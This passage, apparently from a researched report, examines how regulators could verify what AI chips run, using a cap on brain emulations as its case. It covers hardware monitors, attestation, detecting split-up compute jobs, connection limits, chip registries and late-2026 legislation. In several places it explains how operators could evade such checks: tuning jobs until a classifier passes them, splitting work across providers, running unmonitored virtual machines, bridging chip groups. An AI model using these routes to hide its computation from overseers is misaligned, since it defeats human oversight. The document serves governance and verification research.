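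A log of the chip's operations would not settle the question either, because it would list multiplications of large tables of numbers (matrices), as it would for a chatbot. Petrie and Aarne warn that each accelerator in a large AI job may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications, so they want to monitor the data that passes between chips. Such monitoring might expose an emulation that replaces each neuron with its own small network and keeps the real brain's wiring, because the connections would be sparse and irregular. It would probably not expose one large network trained to behave like the lawyer.

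The verifier could question the network, but a chatbot told to play the lawyer might give similar answers, and an emulated lawyer could pretend to be a chatbot. The network's training history might be better evidence. If it learned from recordings of the lawyer's brain, reliable records of its training data would show that. But the operator might have trained it on unmonitored chips and then declared it an ordinary model.

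### What hidden work still consumes

A brain emulation running in a confidential virtual machine would still occupy thousands of chips, fill their memory and draw megawatts for as long as it ran. Under homomorphic encryption or indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), it would need vastly more memory, power and time. A current probe works just as well on a chip whose memory is encrypted, so a check based on power signatures would keep the same strengths and weaknesses.

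More detailed readings can also reveal what encryption is supposed to hide. Gloria Z cites the CounterSEVeillance attacks, which used a processor's performance counters to recover secrets from a protected virtual machine. A regulator who demanded such readings from every chip might therefore expose customers' data, so they would have to choose readings coarse enough to be safe.

### A monitor beside the chip

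The verifier could place a check inside, where the data is readable, and let only the verdict out. The most ambitious hardware proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) describe an accelerator sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor, called the guarantee processor. In their preferred design, the guarantee processor controls an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the accelerator.

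The guarantee processor can read what passes through the interlock, apply an agreed rule, and either sign a statement or block the work. It sees data before encryption and after decryption, so encrypting everything that leaves the enclosure would not hide it from the check. The signed statements, which Petrie and colleagues call receipts, record what data a chip processed and how. Other chips can combine receipts into a more general statement. In one of their examples, a company that runs simulations proves that its chips did no AI work in a given month. Under a cap on emulations, an AI company might want to prove that its chips ran no emulations.

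For a rule this specific, the guarantee processor would have to know which operations the chip performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer declare each operation and the guarantee processor rerun a random sample of them. They estimate that an AI accelerator starts about 10 small programs a second, each taking a kilobyte to describe. An emulation running at normal speed and starting three per step would start 30,000 a second. Describing them would take 30 megabytes a second per chip, or at least 210 gigabytes a second for a whole emulation on 7,000 chips. The log should compress well because the same three programs would keep repeating, but the sampling would also have to keep up with 30,000 programs a second on each chip.

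Alternatively, the guarantee processor could classify unmodified work from its code, power use and communication. Petrie and Aarne expect this to flag some permitted jobs and miss some forbidden ones, and an operator who knows how the classifier works could adjust a forbidden job until it passed. They suggest saving logs and rechecking them with later classifiers, which might catch cheating that the first one missed. They also consider having a language model inside the enclosure read the code, so that the developer could be sure that only the model's verdict leaves.

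A flexHEG rule could restrict emulations without requiring the verifier to recognise them, by letting chips communicate quickly only within small fixed groups and very slowly with anything outside them. Petrie and colleagues propose this limit as a way to exempt small users from other rules. An emulation running at normal speed needs thousands of chips to exchange spikes constantly, so it should not fit in a group of, say, a few hundred. Licensed emulations and large AI jobs would need exemptions from the limit.

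All of this depends on the enclosure. Verifying past work only requires that an operator can't open many enclosures without leaving evidence. To prevent forbidden work, the enclosure must disable the chip before an attacker gets in. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably compromise the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. The parties must also trust the supply chain for the enclosures and processors, and agree on who can change the rules. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the hardware built in would displace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Replacing the network card of an existing accelerator would be quicker, but an attacker might find the new card easier to disconnect.

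### A monitor inside a TEE

Gloria Z proposes auditing AI services with hardware that companies already sell, in a post that came out of a MIRI fellowship and does not necessarily represent the institute's view. Users of confidential AI services can already request an attestation report to check that the service keeps their conversations private. An auditor could use the same process to check that the service's software follows a rule. For instance, the software might record how much computation each request used, add a summary to a public log that nobody can alter, and pass every request through a safety filter. The auditor would see the summaries and the hash of the software, but no conversations.

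Software that hosts emulations could similarly report how many licensed mind files it was running and decline to load any others. But the auditor would have to make several assumptions:

- The attestation is genuine, which depends on the chip maker's honesty and is doubtful if the operator has physical access.
- The hash covers everything that affects what the software does, including its settings. Gloria Z notes that an audit of WhatsApp's system by the security firm Trail of Bits found many ways for this to fail.
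- Somebody has checked the source code and confirmed that the running program was built from it.
- No other work is running elsewhere on the same hardware.

The last of these is the biggest gap. The operator could start a second confidential virtual machine without the monitor, and neither machine could access the other's contents. Gloria Z calculates that if 1% of the GPUs at a 10,000-GPU site escaped monitoring, they could do 10^24 operations in about 100 days. That number of operations is the strict threshold for AI training in a treaty that MIRI has proposed.

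A cap on emulations could work with a larger monitoring gap, because an emulation needs so much memory. If an emulation fills at least 7,000 H200s, an unmonitored 1% could hold a complete one only at a site with at least 700,000 chips, unless the operator kept most of it in slower memory and accepted a slow emulation. The flexHEG interlock would close the gap more directly, since every job on the chip must pass through it, but it requires new hardware. Gloria Z would combine the monitor with power readings, memory puzzles and re-running of samples, and thinks there is no settled way to account for all of a site's computation.

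### Who has a legitimate reason to hide

An honest operator may have customers' medical records or business plans on its chips, as well as its own trade secrets. If a regulator banned encryption so that it could look for emulations, thieves and foreign intelligence services could read this data too. Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that hardware could verify claims without exposing it. They dismiss purely cryptographic proofs as "egregiously expensive" for AI. Even the faster proof systems of 2026 probably cost too much for most operators to use on every job.

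A monitor that reports only a verdict protects operators as long as nobody changes what it reports. Petrie and colleagues worry that governments could use flexHEG for mass surveillance. They propose that the chips accept new rules only if several independent parties have signed them, that anyone can inspect the design, and that the chips never send reports without the owner's knowledge. Owners might also have a permanent right to return to a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on the size of a group of chips. But an operator could then escape a later cap on emulations, unless the minimal rules already made emulations impossible.

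Emulated people would have an even stronger reason to want encryption, because their memories and thoughts would be data on the chip. Anyone who copied a mind file could run another copy of that person and question it or force it to work. A regulator who weakened encryption to enforce a cap would make it easier to steal the files needed to make illegal copies. An emulated person might therefore accept a monitor that confirms her licence but refuse one that stores samples of her memory for later inspection. The two monitors would differ by only a few lines of code, so she would want a say in changes to that code, or at least a lawyer to represent her.

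The tamper response in flexHEG would also be dangerous for an emulated person. When the enclosure detects an attack, it erases the secret information inside and permanently disables the chip. A false alarm would leave an AI company with an expensive chip to replace, but the emulated person could lose everything that had happened to her since her last save, or her life if there was no other copy.

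## Spreading one program over many chips and sites

Most of the methods so far judge one chip, server or building at a time. A verifier could judge every chip correctly and still miss an emulation spread over thousands of them. Dividing 86 billion neurons among 7,000 to 21,000 H200s would put 4 to 12 million neurons on each, and Golosio and colleagues' published macaque model had 4.1 million. Even a classifier that recognised spiking simulations perfectly might therefore label the emulation as several thousand ordinary neuroscience jobs.

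Reporting thresholds can fail in the same way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with links faster than 100 gigabits a second. Even 21,000 H200s reach only about 2 × 10^19 operations a second at their peak, so one emulation would have stayed below the threshold without being split.

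When an AI developer has to split a job to stay under a threshold, this is called structuring, a term from banking, where customers divide a large deposit to avoid a report. Ansari cites a calculation that training the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could have been passed off as 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each.

### Adding up jobs across cloud providers

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud providers could detect a training run split up this way mostly from records they already keep. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, that each knows its customers and logs their chip use and network traffic, that providers will share what they know with one another or a regulator, and that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months.

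Each provider would check a job against thresholds for total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between machines. A job above all three would count as training, and a job above one or two would count as potential training. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 total operations per job, a hundredth of the 10^26 at which the executive order required developers to report a training run. If a developer split a run of 10^26 operations evenly into dozens of jobs, each job would therefore still exceed the threshold.

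The regulator or providers would then add up each customer's flagged jobs. They would include jobs that ran one after another, and simultaneous jobs that exchanged more than a set amount of data, since the parts of one training run have to share their updates. An inspector would investigate any customer whose total passed the legal threshold, or whose chips were fast enough to train a frontier model in three or four years.

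Seferis and Fist point out that disguising a job can add activity but cannot remove the computation the job needs. They concede that their method would fail if the parts of a run exchanged almost no data. In the experiments they cite, developers cut communication about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion parameters. Ansari reports that startups have since trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Seferis and Fist did not test their method on any provider's records.

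Rahman and Tajdari note that the argument holds only if each provider can classify the jobs on its own chips. Seferis and Fist ask for rough labels and accept many false alarms, because they expect few customers to be large enough to flag. But 10^26 operations over three years is about 10^18 per second, the peak speed of roughly 1,000 H200s, and a company serving a popular AI model may well use more than that. To avoid inspecting all such companies, a regulator would need a classifier to exclude inference from the totals, and any training disguised well enough to pass as inference would be excluded too.

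If the classifier missed 40% of the parts at random, the total would still include 60% of the work. But a disguise that works on one part will probably work on all of them, and then the total would include none of it. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught nearly all training spread over several GPUs, but those GPUs were in one machine.

The rough thresholds would catch a human emulation today, since it would need at least 7,000 chips and 1,000 trigger an inspection. This may change before emulations are worth hiding. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) assumes that an H100 rents for $5 an hour. At that price, 7,000 chips cost $35,000 an hour, and an emulated lawyer who billed $500 an hour could pay for only 100. Emulations would therefore not threaten lawyers' wages until the cost of running one had fallen about 70-fold. If the cost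 fell because each chip did 70 times as much computation, an emulation would fit on 100 chips. A threshold set at the combined speed of 1,000 of today's chips would still flag it, but would also flag anybody who rented 15 of the faster ones.

### What one half of a brain would send the other

Relatively few connections join the brain's two hemispheres, so they make a convenient test of how far apart the parts of an emulation could be. Textbooks usually put the number at about 200 million axons, the long fibres that carry spikes. If each axon carried eight spikes a second, the average in Golosio and colleagues' test network, 1.6 billion spikes would cross between the hemispheres every second.

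Each spike needs to cross only once, because the receiving side can store the synapses it leads to. The message must say which axon fired, and picking one out of 200 million takes 28 bits. The step in which the message belongs gives the time. The traffic in both directions together is then

200 million × 8 × 28 bits ≈ 45 gigabits a second,

or 5.6 gigabytes a second.

Better compression would reduce this somewhat. In a step of 0.1 milliseconds, an axon fires with probability p = 0.0008. If axons fired at random, the least information that could describe them would be

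[−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)] / p ≈ 12 bits per spike,

which brings the traffic down to about 19 gigabits a second. Average firing rates in a real brain are also uncertain, and at one spike a second the 28-bit figure would be under 6 gigabits. All of these estimates would fit on a single 100-gigabit link, the speed in the executive order's definition of a reportable cluster.

Delay is more restrictive. The biological delays in Feng and colleagues' whole-brain simulation averaged 7.6 milliseconds, and light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the simulation ran at normal speed, a spike could therefore travel about 1,500 kilometres over a direct cable and still arrive on time. Delays in the network equipment would shorten that distance. The fastest axons would set a tighter limit. If some delivered their spikes in 2 milliseconds, the two halves of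 the simulation could be at most 400 kilometres apart.

An emulation running ten times slower than a real brain would have ten times as long to deliver each spike. The 7.6 milliseconds would become 76, enough for about 15,000 kilometres of cable, and the traffic would fall to 4.5 gigabits a second. Distance would then be much less of an obstacle, but the emulated lawyer would take ten days to do a day's work.

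These links would still be conspicuous. The full-speed traffic comes to about 480 terabytes a day, compared with the roughly one terabyte of text a day that Rinberg and colleagues attribute to inference servers. A provider that logged traffic between its customers' machines and outside addresses should see a heavy, constant stream while the emulation ran, even if the data was encrypted. It would not know that the stream consisted of spikes, and it would have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a company copying files to a second site.

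Training can require much less frequent communication between sites. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the computers that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and developers could vary the interval to obscure the pattern. An emulation that computes each step from equations would be too slow to be practical at that interval. If its halves exchanged spikes once every 38 minutes, and each exchange covered 7.6 milliseconds of brain time, emulating one second of brain time would take about three and a half days.

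### Would limits on connections stop an emulation?

O'Gara and colleagues discuss two ways to stop people from joining chips into large clusters. The first, a fixed set, works like the flexHEG rule that lets chips communicate quickly only within small groups. The second is an adjustable cap, where each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips it communicates with and connects to no more than a permitted number. A regulator could raise the cap for licensed users. For example, a company licensed to run one emulation might get a cap just large enough to run it.

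Ansari describes a proposal, from a US government request for comment, to hold traffic outside an authorised group below 1 gigabyte a second per chip. The limit was meant for training, in which chips exchange huge volumes of updates. It would not block the traffic between the hemispheres of an emulation. That traffic is 5.6 gigabytes a second, which, shared among the 3,500 or more chips in each half, is at most 1.6 megabytes a second per chip, about 1/600 of the limit.

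Each group of chips would probably emulate less than half a brain, so more spikes would have to cross between groups. About 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex, and most of the others are in the cerebellum, where they connect mainly to nearby cells. If every spike in the cortex had to reach every group of 256 chips, each group would receive about 540 gigabytes a second at 34 bits per spike, or 2.1 gigabytes per chip. That is twice the proposed limit, but the actual traffic would be lower because most connections in the cortex are short. The limit might slow an emulation without stopping it.

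A limit of a megabyte a second would be much more likely to work, and some AI inference could run under it because text takes little data. But filling an H200's memory from outside the group would take 39 hours, so changing models would be hard. Ansari found no quantitative study of what limit would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate scientific computing. Nobody has published one for emulations either, and networks trained to imitate neurons might need different traffic.

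O'Gara and colleagues also warn that an attacker who compromised a few devices could use them as a bridge between groups, and that data might take a slower route through the main processor. Both weaknesses would be worse with an emulation, because less data would need to pass between groups. Replacing faulty chips is also difficult, because a fixed set has to admit the replacement without admitting extra chips.

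### Extra copies need no connection

A cap on copies can be evaded more simply. An operator with a licence for one emulated lawyer could run a second on chips rented from another provider, and the two copies would not need to exchange data. Seferis and Fist expect detection to fail in this kind of case. Splitting a training run into parts that barely communicate may make it less efficient, but two complete emulations lose no efficiency by running separately.

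Network monitoring would not connect the two jobs, and neither would a limit on group size, as long as each copy fitted inside a permitted group. The verifier would have to find out that both jobs belonged to the same operator or started from the same mind file. Attestation could reveal a shared mind file, but only if the providers pooled their reports and the records linking each saved state to the one before it.

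### Records, registries and location checks

Verifiers have several other ways to connect jobs or find chips. Ansari rated the readiness of these methods in April 2026, calling them "near-term" if they need engineering but no basic research.

| Measure | What the verifier learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' usage records | Each customer's chip-hours, traffic and power | Deployable now |
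| Customer identity checks | Who rents large amounts of computing | Near-term |
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip, from factory to destruction | Near-term |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Limits on connections | That groups of chips stay below a set size | Speculative inside chips; near-term for limits imposed from outside |

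A single provider can add up a customer's jobs across its own data centres fairly easily, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), but combining records from several providers is much harder. Heim and Egan propose that providers share information about customers who are approaching a threshold. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. In one common version, the providers hash each customer's identifier x to a number H(x), then raise it to their secret powers a and b in turn. Because

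(H(x)^a)^b = (H(x)^b)^a,

a customer on both lists produces the same result twice. The providers do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, which makes the secret powers impractical to recover.

The match works only if both providers have the same identifier for the customer, so Heim and Egan would have providers record the people who ultimately own each customer, as banks do to deal with shell companies. They also recommend watching for growth in jobs below the threshold, with totals for each region every six months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that one actor may be coordinating all of a cloud provider's apparently unrelated customers.

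A registry covers chips that nobody rents out. Baker and colleagues suggest verifying the owners and locations of random samples of chips throughout their lives. The samples need not be large. They cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an emulation would take at least 12,500 of them. If 12,500 out of 2 million were missing, asking to see 480 chips at random would give a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. But if honest owners had lost track of one chip in 1,000, a sample of that size would include at least one of those chips about 38% of the time. Chips sold before the registry began would also need tracing.

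A verifier can check a chip's location remotely. A server in a known place sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. A reply within 10 milliseconds allows at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is probably within about 1,000 kilometres by cable. An operator can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer unless someone closer to the server has the chip's key. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under a million dollars over several years. The check can show that a chip has probably left a country, but not which building it is in or what it is running.

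### Chips outside the regime

Even good records cover only the chips that somebody has agreed to monitor. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. If 1% of them were unmonitored and each had as much memory as an H100, together they could hold one to three human emulations. Heim and Egan expect a country that acts alone to lose customers to places with looser rules, and its cloud companies might transfer their foreign data centres to foreign owners.

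An emulation running partly on registered chips would leave some evidence, because those chips would steadily exchange data with machines the verifier could not inspect. A rule could forbid heavy traffic between registered and unregistered chips, with exemptions for ordinary customers. An emulation running entirely on unregistered chips would not leave this evidence.

Slowing down a hidden emulation would help less than slowing down a secret AI training run. Seferis and Fist consider their method successful if it delays a training run beyond three years, since the state of the art will have moved on by then. A hidden emulation has no such deadline and could run slowly on old chips for years, although its operator would earn less from it.

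The remaining method is to search for the site itself. A human emulation at normal speed might draw 7 to 17 megawatts, and infrared images can show the heat from large computing sites. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined state could hide a data centre underground or in a building that appears to have another use. But people have to build and supply a hidden site, and Baker and colleagues note that each additional accomplice might reveal it.

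## What the limits mean for rules on AI inference and emulations

No existing method can recognise every emulation or reach every chip, so whoever writes a cap on emulations has to decide how to treat work that the verifier can't identify. An open rule would permit such work, and the verifier would act only on detecting an unlicensed emulation. Under a closed rule, operators could run only programs that they had declared and their chips had attested, and anything else would be a breach, even if it was harmless.

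### The open rule and its false alarms

An open rule needs a classifier that recognises emulations, and none exists. Rahman and Tajdari trained theirs to recognise AI training using recordings of 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised. The nearest equivalent for emulations would be recordings of spiking simulations, but a classifier trained on those would probably miss an emulation built from trained networks. The verifier might never find out, because a site with a well-hidden emulation would set off no more alarms than a site without one.

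Even a good classifier would raise too many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's detected 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest. Suppose a classifier did equally well on some forbidden job, and the verifier used it once on each of 10,000 chips, ten of which were running that job. It would flag

10 × 0.989 ≈ 10 chips running the forbidden job

9,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 306 chips running something else.

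About 3% of the flags would be correct, so inspectors would investigate about 32 chips for every violation they found. These rates are for detecting AI training. Nobody has measured the rates for emulations, and they could easily be worse.

The verifier can adjust the balance between false alarms and missed detections by moving the classifier's threshold. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to set it low, to catch every training run, and a cloud company to set it high, to avoid flagging its customers. In this example, half the flags would be right if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.1% without any loss of detection. In practice, raising the threshold would make the classifier miss more jobs, probably disguised ones first.

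Checking each chip several times can help much more. The table shows what would happen if the verifier investigated only chips flagged in every check and the classifier's errors were independent.

| Checks per chip | Forbidden jobs flagged (of 10) | Permitted jobs flagged (of 9,990) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 306 | 3% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 51% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 97% |

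But the errors may not be independent. Repeated checks remove errors caused by passing events, such as a program starting up, but not errors caused by the job itself. An inference service that looks like training at nine o'clock will probably still look like training at ten. If the same 306 chips caused the false alarms every time, the share of correct flags would stay at 3% no matter how often the verifier checked. If only a tenth of the false alarms were persistent, three checks would still wrongly flag about 31 chips, and only 24% of the flags would be right.

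The false-alarm rate is also a problem for a verifier who acts on any single flag to catch a job that is detectable only occasionally. At a rate of 3.06%, a chip running only permitted programs would be flagged about 88 times a day if checked every 30 seconds.

The example doesn't translate directly to a human emulation, which would fill thousands of chips instead of ten. If a classifier recognised emulations at the same rates, an emulation that filled 7,000 of the site's 10,000 chips would raise about 7,000 flags, compared with about 306 on an ordinary day. But a large weather model on 7,000 chips could raise as many flags by mistake, because every chip would run the same program and the classifier would tend to flag either all of them or none. The verifier would therefore have to count jobs instead of chips. If ten of 10,000 large jobs around the world were emulations, only 3% of flags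 would be correct, as in the example.

### The closed rule and its list

A closed rule permits only programs on an approved list, so nobody has to recognise an emulation. The verifier needs the list, attestation from every chip, a registry to find chips that send no reports, and a signature check or sampled re-runs to catch an operator whose attestation is false. Running a program that nobody can classify is a breach because the program isn't on the list. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, who knows what the program does.

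The rule still fails if the list includes something as broad as Python or a general inference server, if an operator has extracted a chip's signing key and the other checks miss the hidden work, or if the emulation runs on chips outside the registry.

Most of the errors would affect honest users, because any unlisted program counts as a breach. Suppose a site has 1,000 customers and each produces one new version of its software each working day. If a reviewer needs an hour for each version, the site needs 125 full-time reviewers. Automated review could reduce that number, but an operator might learn to fool it.

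Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. A closed rule would carry all of these risks:

- **Privacy:** The reviewers would see trade secrets and learn which organisations run what. Under a cap on emulations, the list of permitted mind files would also be a register of emulated people. A government that wanted to find a particular one would know where to look.
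- **Innovation:** A researcher with a new idea would have to wait for approval before running it. Large companies could employ people to manage this, while a small laboratory might just stick to software already on the list.
- **Power:** Whoever keeps the list could delay a competitor's product or refuse a political opponent's software. If an emulated person could run only while listed, removing her entry would stop her from running at all.

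Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. Harack and colleagues propose single-purpose verification hardware in data centres, along with a data centre that both sides have inspected and that can run checks without revealing their contents. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action, because a device that both detects violations and shuts down chips is easy to abuse. Under either proposal, someone would still have to decide what belongs on the list.

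Advocates can argue that cruder controls restrict too much. Baker and colleagues note that US limits on chip exports to more than a dozen countries target military uses but also affect harmless ones. If sellers could verify how buyers used the chips, companies could sell more of them and the government could still meet its security aims. Similarly, a country that can't check for hidden emulations might ban all of them, while a closed rule might let some exist legally. Baker and colleagues also note that some of the necessary security features are already common because they protect chip owners from attackers.

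Critics can reply that each new mechanism gives attackers another target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that compulsory location checks, a much milder measure, could make chips less secure. A system that inspects programs would have access to far more than a chip's location, and a later government could extend the list of forbidden uses without building anything new.

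On present evidence, a closed rule limited to large clusters seems the best compromise. It would catch a human emulation at today's estimated size and exempt most users. The rule would become harder to justify as chips improved, because if an emulation fitted on 100 chips, it would have to cover many ordinary businesses or miss emulations.

### Why inference is harder to govern than training

Rules on AI inference already face many of these problems. Inference can run on far fewer chips than the largest training runs use. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes 70 gigabytes, which fits on one H200. Rahman and Tajdari's inference recordings included DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, and none of their machines had more than eight GPUs.

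A small gap in monitoring therefore matters more for inference than for training. If 1% of the chips at a 10,000-chip site escaped checks, those 100 chips would be poorly suited to training a frontier model but could run 100 copies of a 70-billion-parameter one. A small inference service would also be below the scale that Baker and colleagues' proposals cover.

Inference is also spread out and continuous. A training run has a beginning, an end and a finished model to inspect, and a regulator can limit the total computation it uses. A popular chatbot will pass any fixed total if it runs for long enough, so a limit on inference has to specify a period. Inference can move between sites from hour to hour, and copies of a model don't need to communicate, so they have no shared rhythm for a meter to detect.

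The largest difficulty is that rules on inference usually concern which model is running or who is using it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test new models for how much they help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with unacceptable risks before deploying the models widely. A classifier that labels a chip's work as inference does not show whether the model passed the test. Even identifying the model may not show whether the developer broke the rule, since a developer is allowed to run an untested model internally to test it, and the chips would do the same calculations if the public were using it.

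A cap on emulations has the same difficulty, because enforcing it requires knowing whose mind is running and how many copies there are. For now, a human emulation would need as many chips as a large training run, which makes it easier to find than a chatbot. Emulations that needed fewer chips would be harder to find.

### Which inference rules the evidence could support

The methods work best when an operator wants to prove something about a service it has declared. The table applies them to five kinds of rule.

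| Rule | Best available evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A declared service must use a particular model | Re-runs or proofs of sampled replies | Other models on the same chips |
| A declared service may do only so much work | Counts by attested software | Work that bypasses the software |
| A site may run only listed models | Attestation and a signature check | No test at a whole site |
| Nobody may run a particular model | Inspection of every capable chip | A few missed chips are enough |
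| A model may not serve certain users or purposes | Customer records and staff interviews | Chip readings don't show the user or purpose |

A regulator could probably enforce the first rule now for small or medium-sized models, if the operator cooperated. The second rule is feasible where the regulator trusts the attested software and the hardware it runs on. A power meter could provide only a loose check on the count. At a 10,000-chip site, even the 5.9% bound from Kimpson and colleagues' A100 measurements would leave room for 590 chips' worth of hidden work, which could serve many users of a banned model.

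The third rule, a closed rule for AI, might suit a company that serves a few of its own models, but it would be much harder to apply to a cloud provider whose customers choose their own software. Nobody should promise to enforce the fourth rule from chip readings, especially once the model's parameters are public. To enforce the fifth, the verifier would need evidence about people, which a more accurate classifier would not supply.

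An emulation licence could probably combine the first two rules. The operator would prove that a declared service started from a particular mind file and ran at no more than an agreed speed. A limit of one copy is closer to the fourth rule, because the verifier would also have to show that no other chip was running the same person. The proof methods have only been tested on AI models, so even proving the mind file and speed assumes that somebody can adapt them to an emulation.

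### What governments had asked for by late 2026

US lawmakers have concentrated on where chips are and who can use them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before they are exported. Within a year, the department would also have to assess other security mechanisms, including "workload verification methods", and report on their cost and how easily someone could defeat them. If it judged any of them appropriate, it would have up to two more years to require them.

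Under that version, a workload check could come up to three years after the bill became law. It would apply only to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not cover an emulation on chips that stayed in the United States.

The U.S. House of Representatives' July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* lists on-site audits, company certifications and timed signals to a trusted server as possible ways to verify a chip's location. According to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page, a committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, writes in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the Act as requiring them.

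Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. According to Eastland, the bill would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips, to prevent their diversion to countries such as China. Two other bills in the package, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. Eastland does not describe any of the three bills as requiring checks on which programs the chips run.

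Some measures also cover rented computing. The AI Overwatch Act includes provisions against Chinese AI companies using advanced chips in foreign data centres. A separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate such access, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In November the department took a first step towards blocking Chinese companies from clusters that could train advanced models. Inspectors don't need to find out which program a cluster is running if the rule depends only on what the cluster could do.

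The chip industry resisted even location tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do it, as Newsroom America reported in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A few weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. Regulators might remember this if the industry also calls workload checks infeasible, although those are much harder.

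Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary testing scheme all relied on developers' reports about their own computing, with no independent technical way to check them. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so even a reliable count would cover training, not inference.

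The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but not inspections of each other's chips. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to cover methods for testing models before release, human control, and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

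After that summit, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A chip does the same calculations whether or not an officer reviews the result, so no reading from the chip could show that either side was keeping this promise. Harack and colleagues rate the ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort.
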